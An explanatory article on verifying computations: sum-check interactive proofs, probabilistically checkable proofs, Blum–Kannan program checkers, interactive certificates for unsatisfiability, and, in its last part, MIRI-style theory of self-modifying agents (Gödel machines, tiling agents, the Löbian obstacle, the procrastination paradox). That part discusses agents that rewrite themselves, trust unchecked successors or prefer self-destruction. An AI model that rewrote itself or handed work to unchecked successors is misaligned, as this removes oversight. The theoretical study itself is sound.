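The method starts by turning logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The resulting polynomial equals 1 when an assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, so summing it over all assignments counts the solutions.

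The three clauses above have exactly one solution, x = y = true, so the simple polynomial g(x, y) = xy equals 1 on that assignment and 0 on the other three. The sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The protocol does its arithmetic modulo a prime, here 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. A prime modulus guarantees that two different polynomials of the form aX + b agree for at most one value of X.

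An honest run goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 1.
2. The prover sends the polynomial s₁(X) = X, which is supposed to equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1).
3. The verifier checks that s₁ has the form aX + b and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 1 = 1, as claimed.
4. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 35, and sends it. The prover now has to show that g(35, 0) + g(35, 1) equals s₁(35), which is 35.
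5. The prover sends s₂(Y) = 35Y, which is supposed to equal g(35, Y).
6. The verifier checks the form of s₂ and that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 0 + 35 = 35.
7. The verifier draws a second number, say 60, and computes s₂(60) = 2,100, which is 63 modulo 97. It then works out g(35, 60) for itself, also gets 63, and accepts.

The number 35 isn't a truth value, but the polynomial is still defined there, which lets the verifier catch a false claim. Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 2. It can't send X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. It might send 2X, which passes step 3 because 0 + 2 = 2. But 2X and the true polynomial X agree only at 0. When the verifier draws 35, the prover has to defend a total of 70, while the true total is 35. It can pass step 6 by sending 70Y. But at 60, 70Y equals 4,200, or 29 modulo 97, while g(35, 60) is 63, so the verifier rejects.

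Whatever a lying prover sends, there is at most a 1 in 97 chance that the first random number lands where its polynomial agrees with the true one. If the first number doesn't land there, the prover has at most a 1 in 97 chance of passing at the second. The prover therefore goes undetected with probability at most 1/97 + (96/97)(1/97) = 193/9,409, or about 2.1%, so the verifier catches a false claim at least 97.9% of the time.

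With two variables, the verifier might as well add up the four values. But for a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, the sum has 2³⁰⁰ terms, while the protocol needs only 300 rounds, each with one polynomial of degree at most 1,200. At the end, the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial at a single point. The prime has to exceed 2³⁰⁰ so that a nonzero count can't equal zero modulo the prime, and this makes the chance of a successful lie less than one in 10⁸⁴. A prover can convince the verifier that a formula has no solution by proving that the sum is 0.

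This check depends on the order of events. A prover who knew that 35 was coming could send 53X + 23. At 0 and 1 this gives 23 and 76, which add up to 99, or 2 modulo 97. At 35 it gives 35, the true value, so the prover could answer truthfully for the rest of the exchange and the verifier would accept the false total. One system could play both parts and check its own sums this way, but only if it fixes each polynomial before anything reveals the next random number. The randomness is a kind of external structure that the system's own judgement can't replace.

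Shamir's extension also turns "for every" and "there is" into arithmetic operations, each of which can double the degree of the polynomial. Shamir kept the degree low by first rewriting the formula in a restricted form, and Alexander Shen soon simplified the proof by adding rounds that bring the degree back down. Both proofs show that IP contains all of PSPACE. PSPACE also contains IP, because a program with polynomial memory can go through every possible exchange and calculate how well the best prover would do, so IP = PSPACE. A verifier too weak to play a long game well can therefore check a prover's claim about which side can force a win.

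### The price for the prover

In the 300-variable example, the honest prover's first polynomial can have degree 1,200, so the prover needs its value at 1,201 points. Computing each value directly means summing over the 2²⁹⁹ assignments to the other variables, and nobody knows a fast method that works in general. Counting solutions also appears to be much harder than finding one. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that Seinosuke Toda reduced a whole hierarchy of problems above NP to counting. A program with an oracle that counts solutions could decide, in polynomial time, any formula with a fixed number of alternations between "for every" and "there is".

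A system might therefore establish by clever search that a formula has no solution and still be unable to act as the honest prover, because it lacks the partial counts that sum-check requires. IP = PSPACE describes what a weak verifier can learn from a prover of unlimited power, so it is of limited help when the generator and the verifier are equally powerful. Work on program checking, which began in 1988, studies what is possible when the prover is no stronger than the solver.

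### Proofs that need only a few glances

*Probabilistically checkable proofs* reduce how much of a proof the verifier has to read. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra, proved that every NP certificate has a longer version, still of polynomial length, that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and if the claim is false, any supposed proof fails at least half the time. The longer version is so redundant that a false claim leaves inconsistencies almost everywhere. As with sum-check, the text has to be fixed before the verifier chooses where to look. The theorem makes a certificate quicker to check, but the prover still has to find one.

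The same theorem shows that, for some problems, finding a nearly best answer is as hard as finding the best one. An extreme case follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026. Dana Moshkovitz explains it in a talk abstract included in Aaronson (2026), *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. Even if some assignment satisfies 99% of a list of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b modulo a large enough prime, finding one that satisfies just 1% is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A program can check how many equations a proposed assignment satisfies by going through the list once.

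### What nobody has proved

All these statements about hardness concern the worst case. A problem outside P has no algorithm that is fast on every input, but most of the inputs people care about may still be easy. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, or differ from NP while existing programs handle every formula that matters in practice.

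No one has proved that the classes differ, either. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE, but all three could still be the same class. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) adds that no one can even rule out an algorithm for SAT whose running time grows with the square of the input's length. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to exclude every fast algorithm, including ones that don't search for a solution. Turing's method of running a program and then doing the opposite is not enough by itself, because it would work just as well if every program could consult the same oracle, and with some oracles P and NP are equal.

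Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he believed P ≠ NP, saw no good approach to a proof, and did not expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine". However, AI models had settled several related questions that autumn, and one of the answers contradicted what most theorists had assumed.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving SAT with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for n variables and some constant c above 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic followed with its own refutation. Neither comes close to polynomial time, and OpenAI's algorithm brings no improvement for problems such as finding the shortest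 route through a list of towns, because translating them into SAT adds too many variables. OpenAI's algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The other result supports the usual view. Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI proved it later the same day. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and VNP contains the sums of such polynomials' values over all strings of 0s and 1s. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two problems: P versus NP is about the power of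 asking whether some string of 0s and 1s has a given property, while VP versus VNP is about the power of adding up a polynomial's values over all such strings.

A sum-check prover has to compute sums like these. The best-known example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for the determinant of larger tables, but they rely on the minus signs. Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c above 0 and all large n. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, though the best known method takes about 2ⁿ (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). An honest prover that can only add and multiply therefore can't compute all such sums in polynomial time. Aaronson had lowered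 his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, and has now raised it to 96%.

But an ordinary program can inspect the individual bits of a number as well as add and multiply, and VP ≠ VNP doesn't rule out that this would make the permanent easy to compute. Computational Complexity illustrates how much the two settings can differ. A program can test whether an algebraic computation of the VP kind ever gives a nonzero result by trying it on random numbers, since a nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point. The corresponding question about a logical formula is whether any assignment makes it true, which is SAT.

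## 1988 to today: programs checked with their own help

The honest prover in the sum-check protocol may need far more computing power than the generator used to find its answer. In 1988 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed a kind of check that avoids this problem. The verifier runs only the program whose answer is being checked, and only on inputs that the program should already be able to handle. Blum and Kannan developed the idea into a theory in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995).

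### What a program checker guarantees

Suppose a program P should compute a function f, and a user wants to know whether P's answer is right for one input x. A *program checker* for f is a procedure that takes x and a number k, tosses coins, and runs P on as many other inputs as it needs. It has to meet two conditions for every x and every program P that stops on all inputs:

- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
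- If P is wrong on x, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

With k = 20, each kind of error has a probability below one in a million. These probabilities depend only on the checker's own coin tosses, so the guarantee covers every possible bug, including one that somebody planted. The guarantee assumes that P's answer to a question never depends on earlier questions.

The two conditions don't cover a program P that is right on x but wrong on some other input. Computational Complexity's *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) notes that the checker may then output either CORRECT or BUGGY. Both are accurate, since P's answer on x is correct and P does have a bug. The definition has to allow both because the checker relies on P's other answers, and a mistake in one of those can look like a mistake on x. A user who sees BUGGY therefore can't conclude that the answer on x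 is wrong, and a result of CORRECT doesn't extend to the next input.

A checker could meet both conditions by ignoring P and computing f(x) itself. For hard problems, the definition prevents this by requiring the checker to run in polynomial time, with each call to P counting as one step. For easier tasks, Blum and Kannan also want the checker to take much less time than P. A checker that fast has to work differently from P, which makes it less likely to repeat P's mistakes.

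The certifying programs that McConnell and colleagues recommend must be written to produce a certificate with each answer. A program checker treats the program P as a black box, so it works even if nobody can read or change P.

### Checking a matrix product with random vectors

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described one of the simplest randomised checks in 1977, before Blum's definition existed. It checks the multiplication of two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B. The entry in row i and column j of the product is found by multiplying each entry in row i of A by the matching entry in column j of B and adding the results. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications.

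Suppose P returns C as the product. Freivalds' test fills a column r with random 0s and 1s, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes at most a million multiplications, so one round takes at most three million.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but P returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50), while Cr = (22, 51), so the test detects the error. If r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the test misses the error, because r multiplies the column containing the error by 0.

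A wrong product fails each round with probability at least one half. If an entry in column j is wrong, then with the other places in r fixed, changing the jth place from 0 to 1 changes the difference between Cr and A(Br) in that entry's row by the size of the error. The difference therefore can't be zero for both values. A right product always passes, while a wrong one passes 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the schoolbook effort.

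### Asking a program about disguised networks

Unlike Freivalds' test, Blum and Kannan's checker for *graph isomorphism* has to run P again. Here P is supposed to decide whether two networks G and H are the same apart from the names of their points.

If P answers "different", the checker uses the disguise trick from interactive proofs. It tosses a coin to choose G or H, makes a randomly renamed copy of the chosen network, and runs P to check whether the copy is the same as G. As before, a wrong "different" almost never passes 20 rounds. P only has to compare two networks, which is what it was written to do.

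If P returns "same", the checker uses P to build a certificate, which is a renaming of G's points that turns G into H. It marks the first point of G by attaching a large cluster of extra points, then attaches an identical cluster to each point of H in turn until P returns "same" for the two marked networks. It leaves both clusters in place and repeats this for each remaining point of G, using a different cluster size each time. If P is correct, this produces a full renaming, which the checker confirms link by link. If P doesn't return "same" for any candidate at some stage, or if the renaming is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY.

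Suppose P only compares how many links each point has. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points with two links each, so P wrongly answers "same". P also accepts the first free match at every stage, because the marks change the link counts of both networks in the same way. But any matching of the ring's points to the triangles' points puts some pair of linked points in separate triangles, with no link between them. The checker finds the missing link and outputs BUGGY.

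### Repairing a program that is mostly right

A user who gets the output BUGGY still has no answer to the original question. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions a program's own answers are enough to correct its mistakes.

The function f(x) = 7x modulo 101 is linear, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Suppose P is right on at least 90% of inputs but nobody knows which ones, and a user needs f(5). The corrector draws a random number r, runs P on r and on 5 − r, and adds the two answers. If r is 60, then 5 − r is 46 modulo 101. The right answers for these inputs are 16 and 19, which add up to 35, or 7 × 5. Unless r is 0 or 5, P never runs on 5, so it doesn't matter if P always gets 5 wrong.

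Since r is equally likely to be any input, so is 5 − r. Each of the two answers is therefore wrong with probability at most 10%, and their sum is right with probability at least 80%. If the corrector does this 77 times, with new random numbers each time, and takes the majority result, the chance of error is below one in a million. Checking every input would be simpler when there are only 101, but the method works just as well for numbers with hundreds of digits.

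All this assumes that P is mostly right, which needs a separate test. The tester draws random pairs r and s and checks whether P(r) + P(s) = P(r + s). If P would fail at most 1% of these tests, it agrees with some linear function on at least 98% of inputs. That function may be the wrong one, since a program that computes 8x passes every time. The tester therefore needs one fact about f that doesn't come from P, such as f(1) = 7. For the 8x program, it uses the corrector to find the value at 1, gets 8, and rejects the program.

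Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that the user can choose the confidence level of both the self-tester and the self-corrector in advance. Together they also make a program checker, which compares P(x) with the corrected value at x if P passes the test.

### What has to come from outside the program

P helps verify itself in these examples, but it can't supply the random choices. If P had advance access to the vector r = (1, 0) used in Freivalds' test, it could return anything in the second column of the product and still pass. In the disguise test, a program with access to the coin flips could pass every round.

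The checker's own steps must also be reliable, and they mustn't share P's faults. Suppose P got 51 in the matrix example because its processor computes 4 × 8 as 33. If the test runs on the same processor and draws r = (0, 1), it computes 3 × 6 + 4 × 8, also gets 51, and accepts the wrong product. Only r = (1, 1) still exposes the error, because that calculation uses 4 × 15 rather than 4 × 8. The chance of catching the error drops from 1/2 to 1/4 per round, and the chance of missing it in 20 rounds rises from one in a million to about one in 300.

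A system that contains both P and a checker can, in that sense, verify its own answers. The guarantee holds if P can't influence the checker's coin flips and the checker's own steps are correct. The checker is usually a short program, so people can test it thoroughly or prove it correct, which may be impossible for P.

### Which problems are checkable

Blum and Kannan also showed that a yes-or-no problem has a program checker exactly when both the problem and its complement, which swaps yes and no, have *function-restricted interactive proofs*. These differ from ordinary interactive proofs in two ways. The honest prover answers only instances of the problem itself, so it needs no more power than it takes to solve the problem. And the proof only has to withstand dishonest provers whose answers are a fixed function of the question, as a program's are.

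A checker built from the two proofs first runs P on x. If P answers yes, the checker carries out the proof of "yes" with P as the prover, and if P answers no, it carries out the proof of "no" in the same way. A program that is right everywhere acts as an honest prover and passes. If P is wrong on x, the statement to be proved is false, and no fixed function can get a false statement accepted except with small probability. Conversely, a checker yields a proof in which the verifier runs the checker on the prover's answers and accepts if the answer on x is yes and the checker outputs CORRECT.

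*Computational Complexity* lists graph isomorphism, the permanent, and all PSPACE-complete and EXP-complete problems as checkable. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. In these cases the honest prover's work is no harder than the problem itself. For example, every message in Shamir's proof for PSPACE can be computed with polynomial memory, so each bit of a message is the answer to some PSPACE question. The verifier can translate that question into one for the program being checked.

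The permanent is a more detailed example of how a program's answers can be used to check each other. The checker works with tables of numbers modulo a large prime. The permanent of a 1 × 1 table is its only entry. For a larger table, the permanent is found by multiplying each entry in the first row by the permanent of the table left after deleting that entry's row and column, then adding the products. The checker starts with 2 × 2 tables and moves up one size at a time. At each size, it tests on random tables whether P's answers satisfy this rule, using reliable values for the next smaller size.

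A program that passes is right on nearly all tables of that size, but it may be wrong on the one whose permanent is needed. The checker corrects for this with a method that Richard Lipton noticed. To find the permanent of an n × n table M, it draws a random table R and uses P to compute the permanents of M + R, M + 2R and so on up to M + (n + 1)R. Each of these tables is completely random on its own. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so the n + 1 answers determine it, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of M. If P is wrong on one 20 × 20 table in 1,000, all 21 answers are right at least 97.9% of the time, and repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes the result as reliable as needed.

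*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) also notes an upper limit on checkability, since every checkable problem lies in both NEXP and coNEXP, the exponential-time counterparts of NP and coNP. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) gives an example that probably falls outside this limit, which is satisfiability for enormous formulas described by small circuits. A polynomial-time verifier can still confirm that such a formula is satisfiable by questioning an oracle, but the oracle has to answer questions that a solver for the problem might not be able to answer.

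### Why satisfiability is still a puzzle

Ordinary satisfiability is no harder than a PSPACE-complete problem, but nobody knows whether it is checkable. The easy half is checking P's answer that a formula has a solution. The checker sets the first variable to true and asks P whether the simplified formula still has a solution. If P answers no, the checker sets the variable to false instead. It then does the same for each remaining variable. For a formula with 300 variables, 300 questions produce a complete assignment, which the checker tests by substituting the values into the formula.

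The trouble is an answer of "no solution". The checker would have to confirm it by asking P about other formulas, and P only answers whether each of them has a solution. Sum-check would need P to count solutions. Computational Complexity's 2004 post, in which Lance Fortnow called the question one of his favourites, explains that all the known proofs seem to need a prover that can count, or at least find the remainder when the count is divided by some number. Fortnow added that it was open whether a prover from anywhere in the polynomial hierarchy would be enough. (The hierarchy consists of the problems with a fixed number of alternations between "for every" and "there is", and satisfiability is on its lowest level.)

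A proof that satisfiability is not checkable would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a checker could decide every formula in polynomial time without the program's help.

Many checkers use a self-corrector, which corrects a mostly right program by querying it on random inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, proved that if any NP-complete problem has a self-corrector that chooses all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Three alternations would then be as powerful as any larger fixed number, which few theorists expect. The correctors for linear functions and the permanent both choose their queries this way, so similar correctors are unlikely to work for satisfiability. The theorem does not apply to correctors that adapt their queries to earlier answers, or to checkers that use no self-correction.

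Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, connected the checkability of satisfiability to well-known questions in game theory and cryptography. They start from Richard Beigel's theorem that if a fast randomised program can solve each of two problems with the help of an oracle for the other, then either both are checkable or neither is. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. One always exists, and in the standard version of the problem of finding one, a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. If an oracle for equilibria were enough to solve satisfiability quickly, satisfiability would therefore be checkable too. The same would follow from the usual kind of proof that cryptography is secure if NP-complete problems are hard. Mahmoody and Xiao take this as evidence that such results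 will be hard to obtain, though they note that there is no consensus on whether satisfiability is checkable.

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) uses a weaker guarantee, under which false statements may have proofs, but those proofs are too hard to find. If a special type of proof with this guarantee exists, a broader definition of program checking covers NP-complete problems.

A user can also check answers by comparing two programs, if one of them is guaranteed to be right on every input. When they agree, their answer is right. When they disagree about whether a formula has a solution, the user uses the program that answered yes to find one, variable by variable. If the solution works, that answer was right, and if not, the other program is the reliable one. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* calls this kind of procedure a selector. It proves that selectors exist even for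 some problems that can't have program checkers unless two complexity classes that seem different are equal. A selector depends on the guarantee that one program is right, which neither program can provide.

Whether satisfiability is checkable in Blum's original sense still appears to be an open question in December 2026. That could change quickly. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses several results that OpenAI released that October, including a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours.

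### Proofs of unsatisfiability for real solvers

Program checkers use only P's answers. A prover can also use the work a solver did to show that a formula has no solution. Modern solvers already record this work in certificates, but these can reach hundreds of terabytes, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a client with a laptop who sends a formula to a powerful server and can't download the certificate, let alone check it.

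Interactive proofs spare the client this work, but the provers in the original papers go through every assignment of the formula, even when a good solver would finish quickly. Czerner and colleagues call a protocol *competitive* with a solver if the prover takes longer than the solver by at most a polynomial factor. They don't require the prover to be fast on every formula, because such a prover would give a fast randomised algorithm for satisfiability.

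Their protocol, which first appeared in 2024, works with a method that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960. The method removes one variable at a time. To remove x, it combines every clause that contains x with every clause that contains ¬x, and drops x and ¬x from the results. For example, the clauses (x ∨ y), (¬x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y) and (¬x ∨ ¬y) form an unsolvable formula. The first two combine to y and the last two to ¬y, while the other combinations give y ∨ ¬y, which is always true. Combining y with ¬y leaves an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

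The prover keeps all the intermediate formulas and turns each into a polynomial. The verifier starts from the last formula, where the contradiction is obvious, and uses random numbers to work back step by step to the original formula, whose polynomial it can evaluate itself. This requires an operation on polynomials that matches each step of the Davis–Putnam method, and the usual translation of logic into arithmetic doesn't have one. Czerner and colleagues found a translation that works, in which "not y" becomes y³ instead of the more obvious y. The two are equal at 0 and 1 but differ at other numbers the verifier may draw.

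The protocol finished 79 of 108 unsolvable formulas within 20 minutes each, all from families that many solvers find difficult. A prover that tried ten million assignments per second could handle at most 33 variables in that time, while this one handled formulas with more than 50. Solving and proving together took about 15 times as long as solving alone, and the ratio grew slowly for harder formulas. Checking all 79 results was about 10,000 times faster than checking the method's ordinary certificates. Communication also grew very slowly, only about doubling when the certificate was 32 times as long.

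The main weakness is the slowness of the Davis–Putnam method. Kissat, a modern solver, was about 100,000 times faster than the prover on the same formulas. Checking one of Kissat's certificates took at most 0.35 seconds, compared with at most 0.0002 seconds for the interactive verifier, but few users would accept such a slow solver in exchange for faster checking. Interactive certification can also be used with other methods. *iSMC* (2026) adds it to a model checker, a program that determines whether a hardware or software design has a required property.

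*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, November 2026) removed the restriction to Davis–Putnam. Its protocol, ResCertify, covers any proof that combines clauses in this way, in any order. The protocol encodes the proof in three polynomials. One lists the clauses, and the other two record which two earlier clauses each new clause comes from. The verifier checks that the list starts with the original formula and contains the empty clause, that each new clause follows from the two given for it, and that those two come earlier in the list, which rules out circular reasoning. It does this by evaluating the polynomials at random points, which takes time proportional to the length of the formula and depends little on the length of the proof.

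The verifier must also check that the answers come from three fixed polynomials of the right form and aren't made up to suit each question. To do this, it questions two provers that can't communicate, or one prover and an oracle without memory. Program checkers similarly assume that P is a fixed function.

Czerner and colleagues tested ResCertify on 2,890 unsolvable formulas with up to 250 variables, and it exceeded the one-hour limit on only 16. For the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker for the same kind of proof. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver, which was not a modern one. The experimental verifier did not test whether the polynomials had the right form, so the speed of the complete protocol is still unknown.

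A verifier cannot tell from the messages whether two provers are in contact or whether an oracle remembers earlier questions. Whoever sets up the machines has to prevent both. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend protocols of this type as protection against faulty solvers, but not against people who want to cheat.

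## 2003 to 2015: agents that must trust successors like themselves

A program that rewrites itself, or builds another program to carry on its work, must decide whether to rely on conclusions that the new program will reach later, on questions that may not have come up yet. This is harder than a program checker's task of checking an answer that already exists. *Self-trust* means that a system justifiably accepts its own conclusions, or those of an equal successor, without redoing the reasoning. From 2003 onwards, several researchers studied whether an agent that reasons by formal proof can have self-trust.

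### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program interacts with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's initial code, its environment and its *utility function*, a formula that scores how well things go. When the search finds a replacement program and a proof that switching to it gives a higher expected score than searching further, the machine switches. The replacement may overwrite all of the existing code, including the proof searcher.

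The proof has to account for the possibility that further searching might find something better. The machine therefore doesn't make a small improvement if waiting would lead to a better result, which is why Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal. It doesn't need exact scores. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

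Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove itself, by Gödel's second theorem. The argument needs a stronger assumption, that the machine's theorems about rewrites are true. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory that proves a falsehood, and a machine with similar axioms could "prove" that a harmful rewrite helps.

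Schmidhuber also considered whether a later rewrite could ruin the machine. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the later ones it makes possible. But the machine may be unable to find such a proof. Suppose the replacement has a proof searcher with the same axioms. To show that its future rewrites will help, the machine has to get from "the axioms prove that this rewrite helps" to "this rewrite helps", without knowing which rewrite it will be. Löb's theorem blocks this inference. The faster subroutine may avoid the problem if the same later rewrites follow with or without it.

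### An agent that builds its own successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. *Tiling* means that an agent is willing to build successors much like itself, with the same goals, so that the design repeats like tiles. In their announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they credited two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

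In their model, an agent reasons in a theory T and has a goal G, for example that a reservoir never runs dry. It takes an action b only when T proves b → G, meaning "if the agent takes b, then G". Now it considers building a successor that will run the pumps under the same rule. Let s be the action of building it. The agent needs a proof of s → G in T, and the natural attempt goes like this:

1. If the agent does s, the successor will take some action b.
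2. If the successor takes b, then □(b → G), because that is the successor's rule.
3. For every b, □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. Therefore s → G.

The agent can establish lines 1 and 2 by studying the successor's code. Line 3 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is b → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an implication only if it already proves b → G. The *Löbian obstacle* is that to prove line 3 for every possible action b, the agent would have to work out beforehand, for each one, either that it achieves G or that the successor won't take it (which makes b → G trivially true).

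The agent relies on T for everything it does, so it seems absurd that it will not rely on a successor that uses T. In MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), the mathematician Weaver calls such results highly counterintuitive, though not contradictory. People readily infer that a sentence is true when a theory they trust proves it.

*A simple model of the loebstacle* illustrates the difficulty with a game in which a series of agents take turns, and each can continue, quit or explode. Each agent goes through the possible payoffs from the highest down and takes the first action that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves will achieve that payoff. Continuing for ever would be best. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that exploding gives the highest payoff, and a successor that considered exploding first would explode. To rule this out, an agent would have to prove in PA that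 PA has no such proof, which would amount to proving PA's consistency. PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent has no proof that continuing is safe.

The agent can avoid this obstacle by staying on as a supervisor. An agent reasoning in T can accept the conclusion of any particular proof it has checked, so it could check each of the successor's proofs before allowing the corresponding action. But it would then have to keep up with the successor forever, and it could not hand over its work or replace itself.

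### Why the agent can't predict every action

An agent that foresaw everything its successor would do could skip line 3. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's argument against building a theory on such foresight, which is that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the *Vingean principle*, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

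*Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to believe that it would try to win because they understood how it searched through possible games. In the tiling model, the agent must likewise reason about "every action b that the successor takes" without a list of those actions.

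Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. They used proofs as the best model they had of this kind of abstract reasoning, because the usual model of a rational agent, which works out the expected utility of each action, does not allow for it.

### Giving each successor a weaker theory

Löb's theorem stops T from proving its own reflection principle, but a stronger theory can prove it. In Turing's progression, which starts with T₀ = PA, each theory after the first proves the reflection principle for the one before it. An agent that uses T₃ can then approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor that uses a theory in this series.

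The designer can begin with T₁₀₀₀ instead, but each generation can still prove less than the one before, and eventually one can no longer trust its successor. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to improve itself, and even for one that changes nothing, because its future self is also a successor with the same theory. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes on open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, calls one consequence the AI suicide problem. An agent with a strict safety rule may prefer to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in the future.

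A chain of this kind can go on forever. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZF. For each n, let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if ψ(n), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". If ZF is consistent, PA can prove each ψ(n) by calculation, so every Tₙ proves that the next theory is reliable. The theories are consistent because none of them can rule out that ψ fails at some enormous number, where the chain would end, even though no such number exists if ZF is consistent.

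MIRI researchers called a design of this type Marcello's waterfall. It allows infinitely many successors, none of them limited to a theory weaker than PA. But the agent still has to change its theory at every step. The workshop notes describe it as a flaw for an agent to want to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code, and the waterfall also has a more serious flaw.

### The procrastination paradox

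Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button, no matter when. Agent n acts at step n and reasons with the theory Tₙ. If Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, agent n does not press it. Otherwise, agent n presses it.

Agent n can reason as follows. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or wait. If it waits, Tₙ₊₁ has proved that a later agent will press it, and whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Either way, a later agent presses the button, so agent n can wait. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

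Each theory in the chain is therefore consistent but proves a falsehood, so the agents trusted successors whose proofs were wrong. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* presents this paradox and the Löbian obstacle as the two ways naive designs fail. Such agents either put off an important task for ever or cannot justify obviously safe rewrites.

The paradox depends on a goal with no deadline and no penalty for delay. A participant in the discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that one could probably prove good behaviour if later success counted for less, since the agents would then lose something at every step. But such discounting would also mean valuing a very long but finite future for humanity almost as highly as an endless one, which not everybody accepts.

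One repair, the *consistency waterfall*, weakens the trust by having each theory prove only that the next is consistent. As in Hilbert's plan, if a theory is consistent, its theorems that every number has some checkable property are true, but its theorems that some number has such a property may be false. An agent can therefore rely on a successor's proof that the pumps will never exceed their limit, provided that a program can check this for any given day, but not on a proof that somebody will eventually press the button. The consistency waterfall avoids the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, according to *Vingean Reflection*, but it covers fewer goals and still requires a new theory at every step.

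### Counting with an unspecified number

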